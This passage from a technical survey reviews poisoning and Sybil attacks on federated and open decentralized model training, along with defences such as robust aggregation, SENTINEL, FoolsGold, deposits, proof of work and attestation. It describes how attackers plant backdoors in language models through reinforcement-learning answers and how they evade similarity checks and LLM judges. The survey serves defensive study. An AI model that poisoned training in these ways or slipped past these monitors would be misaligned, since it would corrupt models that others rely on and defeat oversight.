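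*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, describes two more ways round the rules. In inner product manipulation, the attackers send a negative multiple of the sum of the honest updates. Many robust rules guarantee only that the combined update stays within some distance of the honest mean. If the honest mean is 0.1 and the guaranteed distance is 0.2, the combined update may still be −0.1, which moves the model in the wrong direction. The mimic attack needs no false values. The attackers give one honest contributor's data too much influence by copying that contributor's update, as the three attackers who send 0.8 do in the example.

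Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark because researchers had mostly tested each defence in isolation, against a few attacks. They conclude that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median work well against early attacks such as random noise and reversed signs, but that attacks which imitate the statistics of honest updates are hard to detect. Many of the stronger attacks require the attackers to share what they know. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust aggregation that does not require collusion, so attackers who have never been in contact may also be a threat.

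### Honest contributors with unusual data

Discarding updates can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 1,000 contributors whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, as did norm clipping and the trimmed mean. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Bulyan 81.1%. Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it uses a single contributor's update in each round, which reflects only that contributor's photographs.

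Overall accuracy can hide a loss that falls on a minority. Suppose two out of ten phone owners use a certain emoji, and one weight in the keyboard model matters only for predicting it. Eight phones propose a change of 0 to that weight and two propose a change of 1. The mean is 0.2, so plain averaging gradually teaches the model the emoji. The median and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 2$ are both 0. If every round looks like this, the model never learns the emoji with either rule, even though the coordinator has not accused anyone. The loss would barely affect accuracy on a test made up mostly of other people's messages.

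The same ten numbers could come from eight honest owners and two attackers planting a false completion. The coordinator can't distinguish the two cases using the numbers alone. Making the rule more lenient or stricter doesn't help, because it would either admit both the emoji and the false completion or reject both.

Comparing updates with a reference computed from trusted data can penalize honest contributors. If a contributor's data contain something missing from the coordinator's dataset, their update may be almost at right angles to the reference and so receive little trust. According to Jiang and colleagues, comparing updates with those of other contributors or with trusted data becomes much less effective when data differ greatly between contributors.

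### How many contributors are attackers?

The attacks on robust rules need many attackers. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, attackers made up a fifth of all contributors. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that studies of this kind commonly assumed 20 to 50%, which they consider absurd for a large phone network. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its contributors would be 250 million phones.

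They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of contributors for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the software on each phone. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The devices would then have to escape Android's abuse detection, and engineers would have to keep the attack working each time the app changed. They argue that anyone with those resources could use them for other things, such as bank fraud or ransomware.

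Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 to 34,000 contributors, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. They tested existing attacks and stronger ones of their own, all meant to lower overall accuracy. Under plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of contributors lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points on any of three datasets. Model poisoning by 0.01% of contributors lowered it more, from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters. With robust aggregation rules, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of contributors were attackers, and norm clipping protected as well as the more elaborate rules did.

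A ten-point loss is hard to reconcile with their description of plain averaging as highly robust. The result for norm clipping is more convincing, and it is a good reason not to deploy Krum on a fleet of phones. But it does not cover backdoors, which do not reduce general accuracy. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the same share of contributors, 0.01%, was enough to plant a backdoor, although the coordinator used plain averaging. Caps on update size have also worked less well on text than on images.

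Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already prevents Sybil attacks. If someone can run millions of fake accounts, they write, the provider should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Whether their case for simple detection carries over to an open network therefore depends on that network's admission control.

Open language-model runs do not meet this premise by default. An attacker can join with its own machine and doesn't have to hijack anyone's phone. The groups are also much smaller. Covenant-72B included an average of 16.9 updates per round, so one accepted malicious update would make up about 6% of the total, nearly 600 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. In Agora's public run, each of the 330 contributor nodes was 0.3% of the total, or 30 times that share. A place in Covenant-72B costs far more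 than a $25 phone because it requires eight data-centre processors, but three or four places would give an attacker about the 20% that Fang and colleagues assumed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider networks of up to 100 organisations, where one member is a large share of the whole. They think model poisoning is unlikely there because the members have signed contracts and professionals maintain their software. An open language-model run may be just as small but have neither protection. Their experiments used small classifiers, though, so they don't show how many attackers it would take to damage a model with 72 billion weights.

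They also recommend limiting how much data each contributor may use, which they found highly effective against data poisoning. But software on the contributor's machine enforces the limit, so a contributor who has replaced that software can ignore it.

Jiang and colleagues designed FedGuard for a network in which 90% of contributors are malicious. Every contributor trains on a small public dataset as well as on its own data. A model that has trained properly on the public examples should be confident in its predictions on them, and poisoning tends to reduce that confidence. Before training begins, the coordinator simulates honest and malicious contributors and trains a classifier to tell them apart by how far their models' confidence differs from that of an honest reference model. It then applies the classifier to every model it receives.

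Jiang and colleagues report that FedGuard outperformed earlier defences on three image datasets with very uneven data, with 90% of contributors hostile and seven kinds of attack in every round. However, the simulated attackers used known strategies. If a contributor trained a model honestly on the public examples and added a narrow backdoor, the model might well still make confident predictions on those examples and pass.

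### SENTINEL: checking the values between pipeline stages

Robust aggregation compares several proposals for the same weights. In pipeline training, contributors also pass intermediate values to one another, and a false value can corrupt the work of every later stage before the coordinator averages anything. In *SENTINEL* (2026), Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, present a way to check these values in transit, both those sent forwards through the model and the gradients sent back.

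Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages. Each stage has $d$ copies on different contributors' machines, and the verifier keeps a running average of what they send. At step $t$, with $h_t^{(r)}$ as the values from copy $r$, the average is

$$\mu_t = \rho\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_t^{(r)}$$

For forward values $\rho$ is 0.9, so the average changes slowly. The verifier measures how far each new set of values lies from the average in four ways, such as the mean absolute difference and the share of values whose sign has flipped. It then compares each distance $\Gamma$ with the recent distances it has accepted. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of those, it flags the contributor when

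$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

The usual value of $k$ is 1.5, and the system adjusts it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. Five flags lead to a ban, and each run of 100 clean steps cancels one flag. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

In the main experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a model of 600 million weights on 128 machines, with eight copies of each of 16 stages. Two of the eight copies at each stage were hostile. Without verification, many attacks raised the final loss from about 3.82 to more than 7, so the model had learned very little. With SENTINEL, the loss stayed between 3.81 and 3.84 for every attack on forward values. Four attacks on gradients went completely undetected and left the loss between 3.89 and 3.99. They also tested an attacker who knew how the check worked and kept a similar running average to drift away from it slowly.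 SENTINEL caught every machine that did this.

They summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused contributors who are really hostile) and recall (the share of hostile contributors who are caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When three in eight copies were hostile and used a mixture of attacks, F1 was between 87% and 90% on three text collections. The paper's conclusion claims F1 above 85% for models of up to 4 billion weights, but the 4-billion-weight model scored 79.6%. Its precision was 94.9% and its recall 68.6%, so nearly a third of the hostile copies went undetected. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

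The scores were worse for some attacks on a model of 1.2 billion weights. One attack that added noise went entirely undetected. When hostile machines sent values from 100 steps earlier, SENTINEL caught them all, but its precision was 37.5%, so five of every eight machines it flagged were honest, and their owners lost their place. The loss stayed close to normal in both cases, which is good for the model.

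Several conditions limit where the method applies. The verifiers and the first and last stages must be in trusted hands. Only honest contributors may take part in the opening phase, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the experiments, and they must then remain a majority at every stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate how many attackers a network can admit in total if it assigns them to stages at random. With $p$ stages, the honest majority holds everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as the number of attackers $b$ satisfies

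$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\delta}}$$

For 16 stages with eight copies each and a required probability of 95%, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. With 16 copies of each stage, the guarantee covers 19 attackers among 256 machines. The formula is conservative, and a real network would probably tolerate more. The experiments did not test this, because Dolatabadi and colleagues fixed the number of hostile machines at each stage.

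Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that attackers who stay below the threshold can shift the final model only by an amount proportional to that threshold. This protects the model's ordinary performance but does not rule out a backdoor, which they list among the remaining threats. SENTINEL also doesn't check for dishonesty when the copies of a stage average their weight gradients, and they recommend existing robust rules for that step. The gradual backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted changed one stage's weights and hardly affected the loss. Nobody has tested SENTINEL against it, but the verifier would have little to detect in a stage that behaves normally on ordinary text.

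### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Some open networks exchange text instead of numerical updates, so they can't take a median. In reinforcement learning, a language model tries to answer questions and learns from the answers that earn a reward. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a common version of this, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In the setup it studies, each contributor writes answers and shares them, then trains its own copy of the model on everybody's answers.

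An answer typically earns a reward of 1 if its format and final result are both right, and 0 otherwise. For answer $i$ in a group of answers to the same question, training uses the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for that answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If three answers in twelve are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73. Training applies that number to every token of the answer. An attacker who writes a correct solution and slips something extra into the reasoning gets the extra text reinforced along with the mathematics.

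Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks, mostly on a model of 1.5 billion weights. One participant in four was hostile, and each run lasted 100 rounds of training. In a harmless example, the attacker put the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of its solutions to school mathematics problems. After about 40 rounds, almost every answer by the honest models contained the phrase. Teaching the models that 2 + 2 = 5 worked about 90% of the time. In programming tasks, more than half of the honest models' solutions imported a software library of the attacker's choosing, which the attacker could make malicious later. An attacker who submitted only the longest correct answers more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, and so the cost of running them.

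When all contributors answered the same questions, the phrase attack failed if the attacker's share was very low. The arithmetic attack, in which each contributor chose its own questions, weakened only slightly as the attacker's share fell, because the attacker wrote every answer in its groups. This is another reason to be cautious about any general threshold below which attackers are harmless.

Blagoev and colleagues then tried two filters. One, a token check, requires all participants to have the same model. Each participant runs incoming answers through its own copy and checks whether every token was among the 50 that the model ranked most likely at that point. This blocked the phrase and the malicious library. It did not block 2 + 2 = 5, probably because "5" is a plausible enough token after "2 + 2 =", and it had no effect on the long answers, which the model had generated.

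The other filter is a judge, a separate language model that cancels the reward of any answer it classifies as malicious. The judge, which has 14 billion weights, also stopped the phrase and the library. The arithmetic attack succeeded until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. Long answers got past the judge too, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting length to suit the task. They conclude that the filters prevent every attack except long answers, but for the arithmetic attack this is true only by the end of the run. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a summary of the same research, however, reports that the judge could not be used successfully on programming tasks.

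The judge also rejected many honest solutions, accepting only 74.75% of the correct ones taken from the dataset itself. A larger judge accepted 96% of them but also accepted 37% of the answers containing the phrase, apparently because it focused on the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant words. When Blagoev and colleagues asked the 14-billion-weight judge for a verdict without written reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest solutions and 86% of those with the phrase.

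They decided against filtering out answers with unusually high rewards, the nearest equivalent to removing outlying updates. Correct answers are rare early in training, so such a filter would remove the ones the model needs in order to improve. None of their attackers knew about the filters or tried to evade them. An attacker who knew about them might add text to a poisoned answer to get the judge to accept it, much as people write prompts that get chatbots to ignore their restrictions.

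## What stops one attacker from joining many times?

Any rule that needs an honest majority depends on how hard it is for one person to get more accounts. In the earlier example, seven honest contributors proposed values from 0.8 to 1.4, and three attackers who sent −100 moved the median only from 1.1 to 0.95. If one person instead joins eight times and sends −100 from every account, eight of the fifteen values are −100, and so is the median. The trimmed mean is also −100, even if the coordinator drops seven values from each end, the most it can drop.

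### The price of a majority

Suppose a network has $h$ honest identities and an attacker wants a share $f$ of the total. The attacker needs $s$ identities, where $s/(s+h) = f$, which gives

$$s = \frac{fh}{1-f}$$

If a network has 100 honest identities, 50 false ones would make up a third of the total, 100 would make up half and 900 would make up 90%. With the same 100 honest identities, the guarantees of the robust rules no longer hold once an attacker adds 33 identities for Bulyan or 98 for Krum.

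If each identity costs $c$ and there are $h$ honest identities, an attacker must spend $cfh/(1-f)$ to control a share $f$ of the total. A rule that tolerates any minority of attackers therefore protects only against people who can't or won't spend $ch$, so it protects against nobody when accounts are free. A small network is also cheaper to take over than a large one at the same price per identity. The price matters after an attack too, because banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another for free.

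The honest contributors an attacker has to outnumber may be a small part of the membership. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest contributors, each of whom held images of only one digit. They then added false contributors who held images of 1s labelled as 7s. One false contributor made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised the figure to 96.2%. These two made up only a sixth of the network, but they outnumbered the one honest contributor who had any 1s.

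### Fake phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that federated learning on phones is fairly safe from poisoning because hijacking real devices is costly. Cao and Gong replied in *MPAF* (2022) that an attacker can invent devices instead. Free software can emulate many Android phones at once on an ordinary computer, and it gives the attacker full control of each. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the simplest end of the range of attacks because it requires the least knowledge and ability.

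A fake phone has no real user's data, and its owner sees only the shared model that the coordinator sends out. Cao and Gong showed that this is enough to do damage. The attacker picks a useless model with random weights $w'$, and in every round each fake phone sends

$$\Delta_{\text{fake}} = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ is a large multiplier. The fakes pull towards the same useless model in every round, so their effects accumulate. Random noise tends to cancel out over many rounds.

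Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine contributors. Ten fakes reduced a model trained by plain averaging to random guessing on all three datasets. This is unsurprising, since $\lambda$ was a million and nothing limited the size of an update. The trimmed mean lost less accuracy, but 100 fakes still cut its accuracy on a set of shopping records by 32%, and 250 cut it by 49%. The coordinator in these tests knew the exact number of fakes and trimmed accordingly. On pictures of clothing, Cao and Gong also capped the size of updates before taking the trimmed mean. The best accuracy with any cap was 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 without an attack.

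The two papers differ more on admission than on poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed the provider already keeps out fake devices, whereas Cao and Gong assumed it doesn't. Cao and Gong simulated their fake devices rather than trying to enrol emulated phones in a real service, so their results don't show whether a company's checks would have stopped such phones.

### FoolsGold: looking for contributors who are too alike

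Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold, a defence that tries to recognise Sybils by their behaviour. Honest contributors have different data, so their updates should point in different directions. One attacker's identities all work towards the same goal, so their updates should be unusually similar. The coordinator doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and each extra Sybil gives it more evidence.

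For each contributor $i$, the coordinator adds up all past updates into a history $H_i$. It then computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of histories and notes each contributor's highest score, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$. An honest contributor may happen to resemble a Sybil, so a "pardoning" step reduces the similarity for whichever of the two has the lower highest score:

$$c_{ij} \leftarrow c_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{v_j} \quad \text{if } v_j > v_i$$

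Each contributor's provisional weight is $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$. The coordinator divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one contributor keeps full influence, and then pushes them towards 0 or 1:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

It sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, as in the experiments, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above about 0.62 becomes 1. Without this last step, an attacker could make up for a tiny weight by adding more identities.

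Suppose two of three contributors are Sybils with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the third is honest but has a similarity of 0.5 to one of them. Pardoning reduces the honest contributor's score to 0.5 × 0.5/0.95, or about 0.26, which gives it a provisional weight of 0.74. The Sybils get 0.05 each. After the remaining steps, the honest contributor has a weight of 1 and the Sybils have 0.

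*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) compared FoolsGold with the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. In the most extreme test, 990 Sybils joined ten honest contributors and tried to make the model read 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped them and kept accuracy high. The other three defenses failed as the number of Sybils grew, even though Multi-Krum had the correct number of Sybils as an input. When honest contributors' data differ greatly, the Sybils form the tightest group, and Multi-Krum discards the honest updates as outliers.

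FoolsGold has to see individual updates, so it cannot be used with ordinary secure aggregation. It also compares every pair of contributors. This took less than 1.5 seconds for 50 contributors, but *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of contributors, and that the coordinator must store all their histories. With a thousand contributors, there are about half a million pairs to compare.

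### How FoolsGold fails

FoolsGold has no basis for reducing a lone attacker's weight, because that attacker's updates don't resemble anyone else's. It performed worst in the tests with one malicious contributor, and in one of them it penalized an honest contributor as if it were colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues suggest running Multi-Krum alongside FoolsGold to catch single attackers, although Multi-Krum performs poorly on varied data.

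Attackers can also make their updates differ on purpose. If two Sybils want to send the update $a$, one can send $a + \zeta$ and the other $a - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is random noise. The updates look different, but their sum is still $2a$. This worked against FoolsGold when it compared all the model's weights. Comparing only the most influential tenth of the weights stopped it, because the noise was in weights that mattered neither to the model nor to the attack. When Fung and colleagues narrowed the comparison to 1% of the weights, honest contributors also began to look like colluders.

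A more patient attacker can track how similar the Sybils' histories are and send poison only when the similarity is low enough to avoid detection. Fung and colleagues calculated that at a strict threshold this would take at least ten Sybils for each honest contributor who held the relevant data. FoolsGold therefore raised the number of identities the attacker needed, but this is an obstacle only if identities are hard to obtain.

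FoolsGold also goes wrong when honest contributors resemble one another. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided patient records from one hospital system among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model trained with FoolsGold scored 0.889 without an attack.

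Five Sybils then joined and sent random updates with independent noise added to each. The hospitals' updates were more alike than the Sybils', because the hospitals were all learning the same medical patterns. Over 16 rounds, FoolsGold raised the Sybils' share of the total weight from about a third to all of it, and the AUC fell to 0.464. Plain averaging would have kept the hospitals' share at two-thirds.

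This test was somewhat unfair to FoolsGold because Tertulino and colleagues left out the step that concentrates on influential weights and used an attack meant to ruin the model. Fung and colleagues had designed FoolsGold against attacks with a specific goal. But an attacker can choose the goal as well as the noise. The scores below are for ten Sybils against the ten hospitals, with four kinds of update.

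| Rule | Identical random updates | Slightly varied | Greatly varied | Trained on real records with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | failed | 0.892 |

Each rule fails in at least one column, so an attacker who knows which rule the coordinator uses can pick the matching attack.

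### Whitelists, credentials and contracts

Tertulino and colleagues propose checking identities before looking at updates. An authority, such as a licensing board, verifies that a hospital exists and signs a digital credential for it. The coordinator counts only updates from holders of valid credentials. In the experiments, this check rejected all 15,785 attempts by Sybils to register an update. The AUC was 0.873 even when Sybils made up 60% of those trying to take part, compared with 0.874 without an attack. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the design of the check, and that the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

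This admission check excludes everyone the authority doesn't recognise. That is acceptable for hospitals, which need a licence anyway. But no public body licenses people who own graphics cards, so the organisers of an open language-model training run would have to appoint their own authority, which would then decide how open membership was.

A well-funded attacker has to deceive or bribe the authority, or gain control of a genuine member. The formula for the cost of a share then stops applying, because a corrupt authority can issue a hundred credentials as easily as one. Tertulino and colleagues recorded each authorisation on a blockchain, along with a short digital fingerprint of each update, so every member could check who had been admitted. The updates went straight to the coordinator. At the prices they assumed, this cost about $28 per round for ten hospitals on Ethereum's main network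 and $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They note that ordinary digital certificates would exclude Sybils just as well at negligible cost, if the members trust whoever runs the server.

A legal contract adds the threat of a lawsuit. This deters a company with assets and a reputation, but probably not an attacker who signs through a shell company or from a country where the contract is hard to enforce. Contracts also exclude people who could contribute but can't afford a lawyer or don't want to give their names.

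### Deposits

Instead of asking who contributors are, a network can require each identity to lock up money and confiscate it if the identity cheats. Honest contributors get their money back, so the deposit can be much larger than any fee they would agree to pay. If an attacker runs $s$ identities with a deposit $d$ each, the expected cost is about

$$s\,d\,(p + ry)$$

where $p$ is the probability of losing the deposit, $r$ is the yearly interest rate and $y$ is the time in years that the money stays locked. Take 50 identities, $1,000 deposits, a 40-day run and 5% interest. The attacker must find $50,000, but if nobody detects the attack, the cost is only about $274 in lost interest. With a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, it is about $5,300.

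A deposit therefore deters cheating only to the extent that the network can prove it. If a backdoor is discovered a year after training and the network has already returned the deposit, the attacker loses no money. False accusations also do more harm, since an honest contributor with unusual data could lose their deposit as well as their place in the network.

Deposits exclude people without savings and favour the rich. Some networks give each participant influence in proportion to the money deposited, an arrangement called proof of stake. An attacker then gains no extra influence by splitting a deposit among many accounts, but can legitimately buy more by depositing more. To hold half of the total influence, an attacker has to deposit as much as all the honest contributors together. Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie write in *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless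 Decentralized Learning* (2025) that existing learning systems that ask for collateral have not dealt with the risk of poisoning by Sybils.

### Proof of work

Proof of work requires participants to solve a puzzle for each identity. The puzzle takes a lot of computing to solve but is easy to check. Participants don't have to show documents or have money, but slow or battery-powered devices may not finish in time.

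The drawback is that honest contributors pay as much per identity as the attacker and don't get it back. If an identity costs $c$ per round, $h$ honest contributors together spend $ch$ per round, and an attacker must spend the same to match their number. Suppose the puzzle occupies one processor core for ten minutes and a core rents for three cents an hour. Matching 100 honest contributors over 1,000 rounds would cost the attacker $500. To raise that to $1 million, the network would have to make each honest contributor spend $10,000 on puzzles.

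Mosqueda González and colleagues designed SyDeLP, a system that tries to reduce the work for honest contributors only. Everyone starts with a puzzle of difficulty $D$, whose steps must run one after another. Extra processors can't finish a puzzle sooner, but an attacker can still solve many puzzles at the same time. Each puzzle includes the contributor's public key and a code from the latest block of a shared blockchain, so an attacker can't use one solution for two identities or prepare solutions in advance.

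The computers that maintain the blockchain discard any update without a valid solution and apply a robust rule such as Multi-Krum to the rest. A contributor whose update passes gains a point, and one whose update fails loses a point. With $\Phi$ points in a run of $T$ rounds, the next puzzle has difficulty

$$D\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

The setting $\alpha \geq 1$ controls the size of the discount. A Sybil that behaves well also earns the discount, and its owner can use the saving to create more identities. Mosqueda González and colleagues prove that an attacker who can create $P$ identities in the first round can have at most $\alpha P$ by the end. The system is safe as long as $\alpha P$ does not exceed the number of attackers that the robust rule can tolerate.

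For example, take 100 rounds and a rule that tolerates 40 attackers. With $\alpha = 1$, the participation requirement never falls, and the network can withstand an attacker who starts with 40 identities. With $\alpha = 2$, an honest contributor who passes 99 times has to meet only 37% of the original requirement, but the network can withstand only attackers who start with 20 or fewer identities.

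The experiments used 100 contributors, 33 of them hostile, who trained a model to recognise spam text messages over 100 rounds. Multi-Krum, set to expect 40 attackers, filtered the updates. In most cases, SyDeLP's score under attack stayed close to its score without one, and it beat two earlier defences. But when the Sybils reversed the labels on their messages and each sent a different update, the F1 score fell almost to zero under all three defences. Mosqueda González and colleagues suggest that measures of similarity between updates may not detect this attack in a task with only two labels.

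These results show little about proof of work, because the experiments fixed the number of attackers at 33 and the puzzles never had to keep anyone out. The experiments mainly tested Multi-Krum. Mosqueda González and colleagues did not build the blockchain, and they left to future work the attack their proof addresses, in which Sybils behave well, collect discounts and then turn hostile.

### Proof of personhood

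Proof of personhood tries to limit each person to one account. A network might scan people's irises, check government documents, or require everyone to attend a gathering at the same time. A CAPTCHA is much weaker because it tests whether a human is present, but not whether that human has already registered. Fung and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs and keys tied to devices as ways to keep Sybils out, but assume in their experiments that the attacker can get past them.

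Personhood checks exclude people who lack documents or refuse to hand over biometric data. They also fit some networks poorly, because participants may be organizations such as hospitals, and someone who owns twenty suitable machines would have to run them all under one identity.

A rich attacker can pay other people to register and hand over their accounts. If strangers accept $20 each, 100 identities cost $2,000. That is little money for a company or a government, but the attacker can't automate the recruitment, and any of the hundred people might reveal the scheme. The price depends on what an account is worth to its owner, so it is probably lowest where people are poorest.

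### One attacker with one identity

These gates limit how many identities an attacker can have, but none checks what an admitted contributor sends. Tertulino and colleagues tested this by having the largest of their ten accredited hospitals reverse its labels. With the gate and plain averaging, the mean AUC over three runs fell from 0.872 to 0.746. In the worst run, AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.480. When the two largest hospitals both reversed their labels, the mean AUC was 0.411.

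Replacing plain averaging with the median restored the score to 0.894 with one dishonest hospital and 0.893 with two. The median could limit the attackers' influence because the gate kept them in the minority, which is a good argument for using both. But these insiders were crude. They reversed all their labels, reported their true amounts of data and did not try to plant a backdoor. The median also can't help when one contributor holds the only copy of a pipeline stage, as in the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, because there are no other copies to compare it with, however much the contributor paid to join.

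## What does software attestation prove about a contributor?

A coordinator can admit devices according to the software they run, without knowing who owns them. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, which could train a model across tens of millions of Android phones. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it couldn't ask users to log in. To keep out fake devices and modified apps, it instead used Android's remote attestation, in which a phone gives a server signed evidence of its condition.

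A device check is especially useful in Google's system because it works without anyone seeing the update. Google could switch on secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, and the servers kept no log of what each phone had sent.

Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that attestation gives "some protection against data poisoning" through compromised devices. They say they do not address attacks in which content farms (businesses that run many real phones to produce material in bulk) steer the model with unmodified phones. Those phones would pass attestation easily. They also don't report how many fake devices the check rejected. The design is relevant to the disagreement between Shejwalkar and colleagues, who assumed that a provider keeps out fake phones, and Cao and Gong, who assumed that it doesn't, because an emulated phone would have to pass Android's attestation before it could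 send Google anything.

### The attestation protocol

Suppose a coordinator wants to know whether a phone is running the approved keyboard app. It sends the phone a fresh challenge, a random number that it has never used before. A protected part of the phone then measures the app by computing a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. The same protected part signs the hash and the challenge with a secret key held in the hardware:

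$$\sigma = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(\text{code}),\, c\big)$$

Here $c$ is the challenge, $H$ is the hash function, $sk$ is the secret key and $\sigma$ is the signature that the phone returns. The coordinator checks the signature against a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the key. It then looks for the hash on its list of approved versions.

Each step blocks a different attack. Without the challenge, an attacker could record a valid answer from the genuine app, replace the app, and resend the answer. Without the signature, any script could send the correct hash, which is not secret. An attacker could sign with their own key, but no manufacturer's certificate would match it. A modified app on a genuine phone gets a valid signature, so the coordinator catches it only because its hash is not on the list.

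The protected part is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor whose code and data the machine's operating system should not be able to read or alter. This section assumes that the signing key stays inside the hardware, although an attacker who owns the machine may find ways to forge attestations.

Even if the key is safe, this basic exchange doesn't cover the update itself. The signature proves which code was on the phone when the hardware measured it. An attacker could let the genuine app answer the challenge and then send an update from a script. To prevent this, the signature has to cover both the update and the computation that produced it.

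### Other meanings of attestation

Attestation can also let contributors check the coordinator. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a server that combines updates inside a TEE, where a random group of contributors must verify the server's evidence before the aggregation can finish. Choosing the group at random makes it hard for a dishonest server to have its accomplices do the checking, and the chance that a forged proof gets through can be as low as one in a hundred million. This assures contributors that the server has added the promised noise, which protects their privacy. It does not directly stop poisoning, because an honest server will still add a poisoned update to the sum. However, an attested server could take a median of updates that its operator cannot read, which would ease the conflict between secure aggregation and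 robust rules.

*Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) uses "attestation" to mean checking a contributor's behaviour rather than its code. In the paper's defence, attestedFL, the coordinator keeps a history of each contributor's updates and checks whether the contributor's model is converging towards the shared one, how the angle between its successive updates changes, and whether its performance improves on a test set. This detection method targets attackers who send made-up updates to ruin the model. Al Mallah and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a backdoor trains towards a steady goal, and so would probably show the progress that the coordinator checks for.

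Some systems mix the two approaches. The framework in *Mitigating adversarial attacks in federated learning based network traffic classification applications* (Ariffin, 2025) collects hashes of each contributor's program and dataset, lists of running processes and open network ports, and the score of a test model. The coordinator uses a trust score for each contributor and chooses the aggregation rule adaptively. When attackers flipped the labels on their data, accuracy fell by 5.33%, compared with 99.6% under Krum. No backdoors succeeded, while other defences let through more than 40%. These comparisons test the whole framework and do not isolate the benefit of attestation.

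### SLAPP: from the sensor to the update

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, try to extend the proof back to the sensor. They designed their system, SLAPP, for small internet-connected devices such as light bulbs and electricity meters. They assume an attacker who remotely takes over a device's ordinary software. Devices of the same model often share the same flaw, so one exploit can let the attacker use a whole product line for poisoning.

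Proof of execution, an earlier technique, goes further than plain attestation. It lets a device prove that a particular function ran from beginning to end and produced a particular output. That is enough for a thermometer that takes a reading and reports it, but training differs in two ways.

The coordinator supplies the shared model's current weights, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for training. A plain proof of execution does not cover these inputs, so malware could run the genuine training function with an absurd learning rate or its own starting weights and still obtain a valid proof.

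Training also depends on data the device has stored over days or weeks, but a plain proof covers only one run. Malware could wait until a meter had stored 120 real readings, overwrite them with false ones, and let the genuine function train on those. The coordinator could prevent this by keeping an authentic copy of the readings and sending them back as an input, but then it would see the private data.

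SLAPP covers both the inputs and the stored data. It relies on TrustZone-M, a feature of ARM's small processors that divides a device into a Secure World and a Non-Secure World. The device's ordinary software runs in the Non-Secure World and can call the Secure World only at fixed entry points. A run has six steps:

1. The coordinator signs a request that names a function $f$, its inputs $I$ and a counter $c$, which rises with every request.
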